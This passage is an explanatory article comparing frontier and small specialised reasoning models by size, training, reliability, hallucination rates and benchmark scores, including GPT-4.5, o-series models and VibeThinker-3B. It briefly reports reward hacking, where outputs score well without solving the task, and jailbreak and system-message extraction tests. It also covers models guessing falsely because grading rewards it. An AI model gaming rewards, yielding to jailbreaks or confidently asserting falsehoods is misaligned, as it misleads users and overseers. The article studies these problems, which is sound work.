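# Frontier language models and smaller specialised reasoning models: capability, cost and alignment compared

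## What is being compared

Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose text systems available at a given time. They write, answer questions, program and operate other software. Developers train the far smaller specialised reasoning models mainly on multi-step problems in a few domains, usually mathematics and coding. On some tests, small models do as well as frontier models. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports competition-mathematics scores for a small model that are level with those of systems more than two hundred times its size. On other tests small models fall well short, and it is rarely clear from the scores alone why, because the models differ in several ways at once.

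### Parameters and size

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It generates text by picking a token, adding it to the text and running again. A model's size is its number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Published sizes range from under a billion parameters to nearly three trillion. There is no agreed cutoff between small and large models, though people often call a model small if it has fewer than about 40 billion parameters.

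A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces blocks of the network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a gating function that sends each token to only a few of them. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), this is the main way production systems add capacity without a matching rise in computation per token. The size of such a model can be given as its total parameters or its active parameters, which are those used for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters but only 104 billion active ones, since each token passes through 16 of 896 experts (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026).

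The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token takes, while the total number determines how much memory the model needs, because every expert has to be loaded whether or not the current token uses it (*Tying the Loop*, 2026). The total also better predicts how many facts a model can recall. In a statistical fit across open mixture-of-experts models, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall, compared with 41% for active parameters.

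The active parameter count can be misleading by itself. The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained a dense 32-billion-parameter model and a 36-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on the same 22 trillion tokens. The second had about a seventh of the first's active parameters, yet it matched the dense model or came within a few points on every benchmark in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It also had a new attention design that the dense model lacked, so the result can't be attributed to the mixture-of-experts design alone. Still, grouping it with 4B models because of its active count would badly underrate it.

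### From raw text to reasoning

Models are trained in stages, and the K2 team's 375-billion-parameter flagship is a fairly typical example. In pre-training, it learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage takes most of the computation and gives a model most of its knowledge. Mid-training continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion further tokens, chosen more carefully, and increased the length of text the model can handle at once.

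Post-training comes next and uses two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked demonstrations. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt a task, a program called a verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. Developers apply the two methods in different orders. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned first, while the K2 team began with reinforcement learning in separate copies of the model for five domains, then merged the copies and finished with fine-tuning.

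A verifier can check a mathematics answer against a known one and check code by running tests, but it has no comparable way to check an essay. This is probably why reasoning training has relied so heavily on mathematics and programming, and why a small model that gets a lot of this training tends to specialise in those subjects.

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the base version of its general model V3 and applied reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The parameter count stayed at 671 billion, but the model learned to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which is what makes it a reasoning model. DeepSeek did not use a second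 neural network to judge the answers because it had found that this encouraged reward hacking, where outputs score well without solving the task.

Small models often learn to reason through distillation, which means training on a larger model's outputs, typically complete worked solutions. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model by distilling R1, its finished reasoning model, and another through large-scale reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reproduces their AIME 2024 scores, which were 72.6% for the distilled model and 47.0% for the other. Xu and colleagues also used stronger teacher models to generate several solution paths for each problem. Strong results from a small model are therefore partly evidence of what a large model could already do.

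The last factor is test-time compute. A trained model can do better if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. When DeepSeek sampled many answers from its reinforcement-trained model and kept the most common one, its score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. Many models now have an adjustable effort setting, including six of the 15 open models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). Each setting can produce a different score, so a benchmark figure is incomplete without the setting used.

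### Three variables under one label

Comparing a frontier model with a small reasoning model mixes differences in size, reasoning training and specialisation, so it is easy to attribute a result to the wrong difference.

Size and reasoning were easiest to confuse in early 2025, when the largest general models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, answered without reasoning at length and reasoning models were separate products. Even then, reasoning models were not always small, since DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was the same size as its general model V3. The two product lines have since merged, as the list of open models in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows. In 2025 Alibaba offered its 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 as two separate downloads, one for direct answers and one for reasoning. Its Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 models of 2026 combine both modes, as does Google's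 Gemma 4. Most frontier models now reason too, so the comparison in late 2026 is mainly about size and breadth.

| Kind of model | Example | Parameters | Long reasoning | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, without long reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 | 671B total, 37B active | No | General |
| Large, with long reasoning | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T total, 49B active | Yes, adjustable | General |
| Small, general | Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | Optional | General |
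| Small, specialised | VibeThinker-3B | 3B | Yes | Mainly mathematics, code and science problems |

A few comparisons come close to changing one variable at a time. V3 and R1 share a base model and a size, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 did better than V3 on broad knowledge tests as well as in mathematics, and attributes most of the improvement on the knowledge tests to science and technical questions. Reasoning training helped the model use knowledge it already had, at least on questions that could be worked out.

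DeepSeek's V4 family is useful for comparing model sizes, because the 284-billion-parameter Flash and the 1.6-trillion-parameter Pro have the same reasoning modes. Pro is well ahead on knowledge, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) attributes to its parameter count. On code and mathematics, Flash at full effort still beat the previous best open model, which has about a trillion parameters.

Specialisation is harder to isolate, but Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) come close in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and used programs to check whether each one left the company's records in the right state. Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning in the same simulated environment and 60.8% after it. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra completed 58.3%, slightly less than the trained model, though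 that gap is within the margin of error. Only the small model had trained in the environment that supplied the test, so its large gain of nine points shows how much narrow training helps on the same narrow kind of task.

Their results are also a warning against treating size as destiny. Before any extra training, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has about sixty times its parameters and managed 43.3%. Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion, scored under 5%, roughly level with a 9-billion-parameter model. Nor does this disorder come only from differences in reasoning training. *Think Fast* (2026) tested open models without letting them write out any reasoning, and measured how long a task, in human working time, each could complete half the time. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reached 1.05 minutes, almost the same as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at 1.10. Llama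 4 Scout, with 109 billion, landed among models of one to three billion. (The prompts were not tailored to any of these models, so some of the weak results may flatter the rest.)

Comparisons within one model family are cleaner, but models of different sizes still differ in other ways. The K2 team pre-trained its 375-billion-parameter model on fewer tokens than its 7-billion-parameter model, and gave the smaller model an extra training stage because it tended to fall into repetitive loops on long tasks. The gap between the two finished models therefore reflects differences in training as well as size.

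### Sizes that nobody publishes

All the parameter counts above are for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers of closed models seldom publish theirs. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) lists the sizes of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast as "Unknown", but gives exact totals for their open competitors. Writers who still want to compare sizes use price or product tier, assuming that the more expensive or higher-tier model is larger.

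Price is a weak proxy for size. The cost of serving a model also depends on the hardware, how many requests the operator processes together and how coarsely it rounds the parameters to save memory. According to Li, this makes size estimates based on price and speed uncertain by a factor of two or more. Price is also a commercial decision. DeepSeek sold R1 as a cheap substitute for frontier models, whereas Moonshot did not discount Kimi K3 in that way, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1, so size may explain some of the price difference, but the prices alone don't show how much.

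Product tiers are a somewhat better guide to size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's minimum size from how well it continues famous texts, on the principle that memorising them takes parameters. The estimates reproduce the order of the tiers within a developer's range. A newer flagship is not necessarily larger, though, because some developers' models appear to have grown a great deal across generations while others have stayed under a firm upper limit. Li's method, which infers size from the recall of obscure facts, has a 90% interval of about a factor of three in each direction, so an estimate of one trillion parameters could mean roughly 330 billion to three trillion. Studies that report that "the larger" of two closed models did better have usually shown only that the more expensive one did.

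### Right once, right every time

Most of the scores above are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem that it solves 30% of the time:

- pass@1 = 0.30
- pass@5 = 1 − 0.70⁵ ≈ 0.83

Evaluators don't know p in practice, so they run n attempts, count the c successes and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the share of all groups of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain at least one success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces this estimator to OpenAI's Codex paper and stresses that it assumes independent attempts.

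A high pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out the successful attempt. With a test suite, the user can realistically hope to reach 0.83. Without one, the user has five answers, each with a 30% chance of being right. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds performance after further training.

In the comparisons that follow, a model is reliable to the extent that it answers correctly, does so on every attempt, and detects its own errors. Pass@1 measures the first of these. The natural measure of the second is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which for five attempts at the problem above is 0.30⁵, or about 0.2%. On the business tasks of Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.7% and succeeded at least once in twenty attempts on 89.4% of tasks, but succeeded all twenty times on only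 10.9%. If every task had been equally hard for it, that last figure would have been about two in a million. The pass@1 average does not show that the model was dependable on a minority of tasks and erratic on many of the others.

Two models with the same average score can differ in how reliably they pass the same task. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each model eight times on auditing tasks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both had a pass@1 of 0.29, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of tasks and Kimi K3 on about 0%. GPT-6 Astra had a higher pass@1 than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 0.44 against 0.28, but passed all eight runs on fewer tasks, at 13% against 18%.

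*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration, or whether a model's confidence indicates when it is wrong, by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its actual success rate. Among answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The paper treats accuracy as separate from reliability, with some reason, since a model that fails every time is perfectly consistent. Its measures of reliability also include robustness to rephrased requests and faulty tools, and the severity of failures. Across 15 models released over two years, it found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability.

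Good calibration is of limited use unless confidence varies with the answer. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score discrimination separately. They take every pair of one success and one failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence.

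## GPT-4.5 against the first reasoning models

For a few months in 2025, OpenAI offered its largest model, GPT-4.5, and its reasoning models as separate products, and tested both on many of the same benchmarks. The results are the clearest public comparison between a very large model without reasoning training and presumably smaller models with it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, as a step up from its general model GPT-4o. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes two ways to improve a model: more pre-training, and training it to reason. OpenAI used more pre-training for GPT-4.5, which answered directly. It had already trained o1 and o3-mini to reason, and it released two more reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on April 16.

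Nobody outside the company knows how far apart the models were in size. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model but declined to give its size or the computing resources behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Taken literally, "largest" means that o1 and o3-mini were smaller. It tells us nothing about o3, which came out seven weeks later. There is slightly more to go on for o4-mini, because OpenAI (2025) grouped it with its "smaller reasoning models" in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's capability and safety tests at release.)

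### Mathematics, science and code

At launch OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini at its high effort setting.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance software jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
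| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

Scale clearly helped with mathematics, since GPT-4.5 scored about four times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but o3-mini scored another 50 points higher. On GPQA, o3-mini led GPT-4.5 by only eight points, probably because the questions require scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, and the larger model's knowledge could partly make up for its weaker reasoning.

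GPT-4.5 and o3-mini each did better on one of two software tests, so the SWE-bench result alone doesn't show that reasoning models were better at programming. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a code repository and a description of a problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. o3-mini easily beat GPT-4.5 on this test. SWE-Lancer uses jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do, and includes management tasks in which the model picks the best of several proposals. GPT-4.5 completed work worth $186,125 on it, about twice as much as o3-mini. OpenAI did not explain the reversal. On a third test, made up of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI (2025) reported in the GPT-4.5 system card that GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini each won at least a bronze medal in 11% of the competitions.

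In the same card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", because it introduced no capabilities beyond those of earlier reasoning releases and scored below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of potentially dangerous abilities.

The reasoning models also did better on longer tasks. In February, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks that take people around 30 minutes half the time. In April, it found that the equivalent task length was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, but it had updated its set of tasks by then, so the results are not strictly comparable. The more interesting result is the small gap between o3 and o4-mini, which scored very far apart on factual questions.

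Size did not measurably improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On StrongReject, a benchmark of known jailbreaks, OpenAI scored each model's safety against the most effective 10% of techniques for each prompt. GPT-4o scored 0.37, GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 and o1 scored 0.87. The gap is likely due to OpenAI training its reasoning models to reason through its safety rules before they answer. Small size may still have made o4-mini easier to trick. In one April test, the system message told the model not to give away the answer to a mathematics problem, and a user then tried to trick it into doing so. o1 withheld the answer 100% of the time, o3 91% and o4-mini 69%.

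The models in these comparisons differed in size, training data and post-training, and o3-mini also used far more computation on each answer, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one factor. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are better evidence that reasoning training raises mathematics scores, because they share a base model. OpenAI's results also show that a large increase in scale, by the standards of early 2025, did not make up for the lack of reasoning training.

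### More answers, more errors

OpenAI tested factual recall with two benchmarks. SimpleQA has about four thousand questions with short answers, and a grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. For both, OpenAI reported accuracy and a hallucination rate, which it described only as how often the model hallucinated.

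On SimpleQA, each model's accuracy and hallucination rates add up to 100% or slightly less. The hallucination rate therefore appears to be the share of *all* questions that the model answered falsely, and any remainder appears to be the share it declined to answer. The calculations below assume that PersonQA works the same way.

| Model | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA false | PersonQA correct | PersonQA false |
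|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 28% | 52% |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 78% | 19% |
| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | – | 14.8% |
| o1, reported in February | 47% | 44% | 55% | 20% |
| o1, reported in April | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

GPT-4.5 has by far the highest accuracy on both tests. The two mini models, which did very well on reasoning tasks, have the lowest scores on SimpleQA. This is what one would expect if recall depends on model size, although OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4.5 on a broader collection of text.

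(The two rows for o1 are a reminder not to read much into small gaps. OpenAI used the latest version of o1 for its April card and warned that scores might vary slightly from those at launch. On PersonQA the accuracy moved by eight points.)

In April, o3 surprisingly gave more correct answers than o1 on PersonQA but also had twice the hallucination rate. Both increased because o3 declined fewer questions. Out of every hundred questions, o1 answered 47 correctly and 16 falsely and declined 37, while o3 answered 59 correctly and 33 falsely and declined 8. The 29 additional attempts produced a net increase of 12 correct answers and 17 false ones. Accuracy rose because it is calculated over all hundred questions, but the share of attempted answers that were right fell from about 75% to 64%. SimpleQA shows a similar but smaller effect. There o1 declined about 9% of questions and o3 almost none,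 which raised o3's accuracy by two points and its rate of false answers by seven.

OpenAI wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. It said it had expected o4-mini's poor result because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. It added that "more research is needed to understand the cause" of the difference between o1 and o3.

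That admission matters because "more claims" describes what happened without explaining it. The explanation for o4-mini is also incomplete, since a model with little knowledge can still decline to answer. The o3-mini model had a PersonQA hallucination rate of 14.8%, the lowest in the table, so small size alone does not cause false answers about people.

Reasoning training alone doesn't explain why o3 declined so few SimpleQA questions. *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, reported that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognise when they didn't know something.

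### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) proposed a general explanation of where false answers come from and why later training fails to remove them. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

The first part concerns pre-training. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random falsehoods, and the job of sorting one from the other. Any language model can serve as a sorter, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The paper proves that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

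error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that threshold, and the usual pre-training objective tends to make it small. With birthdays |V|/|E| is small as well, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. That leaves the sorting error, which is bound to be large for people whose birthdays the model has never seen, since no pattern in the data gives them away. Facts that turn up only once are a guide to how much is missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

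Reasoning can't supply a birthday that was never in the training data, but it does fix errors on questions a model can work out, such as counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model R1 spells the word out letter by letter and reaches the correct answer, 1. In OpenAI's scores, too, reasoning training helped most with questions whose answers the model could work out.

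A finished model could still avoid false answers by saying "I don't know". The second part of the argument is that the tests developers use to judge their models discourage this. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. The authors found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and SWE-bench, were graded this way, with no credit for abstaining.

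They would change the grading. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. They want thresholds like this in the main benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while all the others reward guessing.

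On accuracy alone, o3 leads o1 by 59 to 47 on PersonQA, but a penalty above about 0.7 of a point per false answer would put o1 ahead. With a one-point penalty (t = 0.5), o1 would lead by 31 to 26. On the February figures, GPT-4.5 would have stayed ahead of o1 at any penalty because it had more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. These scores are only indicative because the models were not told about a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions must state it.

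I don't think incentives of this kind can be the whole story about o3, and the paper does not claim that they are.

OpenAI judged o1 by much the same benchmarks, and o1 declined more than a third of the PersonQA questions in April, so something else must have changed between the two models. Heavier reinforcement learning is one candidate, because a verifier that rewards only correct answers applies the same kind of grading during training. OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained either model for outsiders to check. The paper's evidence is also indirect. It offers proofs and a survey of benchmarks but does not compare models trained under the two kinds of grading. Its revised version came out in *Nature* in May 2026 under a new title that includes the claim about grading, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

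### A small model that declines

OpenAI compared two small reasoning models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA in a blog post published alongside the paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini.

| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
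| False | 26% | 75% |

The figures for o4-mini differ by a few points from those in the April card. The older model was two points more accurate, but its successor gave about a third as many false answers. If the successor had declined questions at random, it would have lost about half of its correct answers. Assuming that the two models know roughly the same amount, it must therefore have declined mostly questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

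This is good evidence that a small model's size does not make a high hallucination rate inevitable. OpenAI went further, arguing that small models may sometimes recognise their limits more easily than large ones. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with limited ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of questions incorrectly, compared with the 37.1% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.5, because it declined to answer more often. When it did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, against 37% for GPT-4.5, and it answered only about a third as many questions correctly. The small model might suit someone who mainly wants to avoid being misled, but anyone who needs the answer would still do better with GPT-4.5.

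### The withdrawal of GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 did not last long as a product. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for access through OpenAI's programming interface (API), compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. Even at launch, OpenAI said it was still deciding whether to keep offering the model in the API long term, because it was so large and took so much computation.

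In April 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 would replace GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and OpenAI meant it as a cost-effective equivalent, according to *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini*. API access to GPT-4.5 ended on July 14. When GPT-5 came out in August, only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan kept GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, and OpenAI scheduled its removal there for June 27, 2026.

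This does not prove that scale had failed. GPT-4.5 was the best of these models at recalling facts, and it was replaced while priced at fifteen to thirty times as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI had also presented pre-training and reasoning as complementary, with larger models providing a stronger foundation for reasoning. A more informative test would have added reasoning training to GPT-4.5 and compared it with o1 or o3 on the same questions, but OpenAI's launch comparisons did not include one.

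## VibeThinker-3B in mathematics and coding

Sina Weibo, the company behind the Chinese social network Weibo, released VibeThinker-3B in June 2026 to test how well a small model could do at competition mathematics and programming. The model has 3 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. Anyone can download it and check its size, whereas outsiders can only guess the sizes of OpenAI's small reasoning models.

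VibeThinker-3B followed VibeThinker-1.5B, which the same company released in November 2025. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) reported that the 1.5B model scored 74.4% on the 2025 AIME, against 70.0% for the original R1, which is over 400 times larger. The 1.5B model's base, one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, had scored 4.3%. The paper put the cost of post-training at $7,800 (about 3,900 GPU hours at $2 an hour), compared with $294,000 for R1. Neither figure includes pre-training.

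### The training recipe

For the 3B model, the team started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Alibaba's small coding model, and kept its architecture. Everything new is in the post-training.

Xu and colleagues collected mathematics problems with trustworthy answers and programming problems with tests, then rewrote them to produce many more. A rewritten problem has no known answer, so stronger "teacher" models attempted each one several times, and the majority answer became the label. The teachers also wrote several different worked solutions to each problem, which the small model learned to imitate. Filters removed badly posed problems, solutions with wrong answers or failing code, and text that overlapped with the test sets.

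Fine-tuning on this material had two rounds. In the first, the model made five passes through the whole collection, which included some science and ordinary conversation. In the second, it made two passes through a much harder subset, limited to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts and whose solutions were at least 5,000 tokens long.

The team saved copies of the model at intervals during fine-tuning. For each subject, it picked the copy that found the most valid solutions over repeated attempts, even if another copy was right more often on the first try. It then merged the chosen copies' parameters into one model. For the 1.5B model, this was a plain average of four copies, one each for algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. The idea is that reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model already finds some of the time, so it should start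 from a model that can solve problems in many ways.

The team then applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, code and science, in that order. For science, the verifier matched final answers or multiple-choice options. Each attempt could run to 64,000 tokens from the start of reinforcement learning. The team had trained the 1.5B model with a shorter limit and raised it in steps. When it tried something similar on the 3B model, cutting solutions short taught the model to reason too briefly, and later stages never fully corrected this.

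After training the model for accuracy in mathematics, the team added a phase that rewarded shorter correct solutions more than longer ones. Suppose three correct attempts at a problem take 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens. Each would normally receive a reward of 1, but in this phase they receive 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. The total is still 3, so correct attempts as a group gain no extra advantage over wrong ones.

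Training on one subject after another can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier. To combine the skills in one model, the team collected correct solutions from the copies saved after the mathematics, code and science stages, and fine-tuned a single model on them. This is self-distillation, since the model learns from earlier versions of itself. The team prioritised correct solutions to which the model being trained assigned a fairly low probability, because it would learn little from solutions it was already likely to write. The team left out the most improbable solutions, which were often noise or formatting errors.

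A final round of reinforcement learning trained VibeThinker-3B to follow instructions. Programs checked requirements such as format, order and number of items, and separate reward models graded open-ended replies.

### Favouring problems the model solves half the time

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and so nothing to learn. The team therefore gives each problem a weight that depends on the success rate p and is highest when p is one half:

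w(p) = exp(−γ × D(p))

D(p) = p × ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures the distance from an even chance. The constant γ sets how sharply the weight falls. Neither VibeThinker report gives a value for γ, so the table shows two possibilities.

| Success rate p | D(p) | Weight if γ = 1 | Weight if γ = 3 |
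|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The weight multiplies the advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from a given attempt. In the standard method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A correct attempt has an advantage of 1 when the success rate is 0.5, and 3 when it is 0.1, because a success is then rare and therefore more informative. With γ = 1, the weight reduces that 3 to about 2.1, so a success on the harder problem still counts for about twice as much as one on a problem with a success rate of 0.5. It would count for less only if γ were above about 3.

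Averaged over all attempts, right and wrong, however, the push from a problem with a success rate of 0.1 is already only 0.6 times the push from one at 0.5, and the weight (again with γ = 1) lowers this to about 0.42. The team's rule therefore strengthens GRPO's existing preference for problems near 0.5. It may well help, but the report does not include a run with γ set to zero, which would turn the rule off. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka makes the same criticism of the whole pipeline, arguing that without controlled comparisons for each stage, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the weighting, the self-distillation or the data.

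### Scores beside much larger models

The table shows some of the percentage scores that Xu and colleagues report. LiveCodeBench and OJBench are sets of programming problems whose solutions are marked automatically by running tests.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
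| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

On AIME 2026, VibeThinker-3B is roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and on LiveCodeBench it is level with DeepSeek V3.2. It scores far higher than Qwen3.5-4B on all three mathematics and coding tests, so general progress in small models does not fully explain its results.

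VibeThinker-3B does much worse on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, where it trails Gemini 3 Pro by 21.7 points. The VibeThinker team attributes the gap to a lack of knowledge, which is plausible because the questions draw on specialist facts in biology, physics and chemistry.

Missing knowledge is a less obvious explanation for the gap on OJBench. This is a programming test with automatic marking, the kind of task on which the small model is supposed to keep up, yet it trails Gemini 3 Pro by 20.2 points, almost as much as on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek V3.2 leads it by less than a point on LiveCodeBench but by almost ten on OJBench. Missing knowledge could still be part of the reason, since hard contest problems often depend on knowing an obscure algorithm. The small model could also be making mistakes in longer or more intricate arguments. The report does not analyse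 the failures, so the cause is unknown.

Problem difficulty seems to affect the comparison in mathematics too. VibeThinker-3B is 2.6 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2026, but 6.7 points behind on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems, and 8.2 points behind on the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT). Many large models score above 90% on the AIME, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher.

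The team also tested the model on eight LeetCode programming contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026. Each contest had four problems, and the model attempted each problem four times, for a total of 128 submissions. It passed the hidden tests on 123 of them, compared with 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 124 for Gemini 3 Flash, 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These results are impressive, but they rest on 32 problems, not the 128 reported in The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. Four of the five failures came in one contest, where seven other models also scored 12 out of 16. All eight models probably failed the same problem on every attempt. The lower half of the ranking is also odd, with GLM-5 scoring 98 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranking below the much cheaper GPT-5 mini. The rivals' effort settings might explain this, but the report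 doesn't give them.

"Coding" in all of these tests means writing one self-contained program to solve a stated problem. Raschka points out that, according to the developers' model card, the model had no training in calling tools or in agentic programming, where a model works through an existing codebase and runs commands.

### Thirty-two attempts and a vote

The team reports a second set of scores, for a method it calls Claim-Level Reliability Assessment. The model attempts a problem 32 times. From each attempt it extracts the final answer and the five claims that mattered most to the solution. It then tries to refute each claim and marks it 1 if it holds up and 0 if it doesn't. The reliability of an attempt is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power:

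r = (surviving claims / 5)⁵

The power makes the penalty for a single bad claim severe:

- 5 of 5 claims survive: r = 1
- 4 of 5 claims survive: r ≈ 0.33
- 3 of 5 claims survive: r ≈ 0.08

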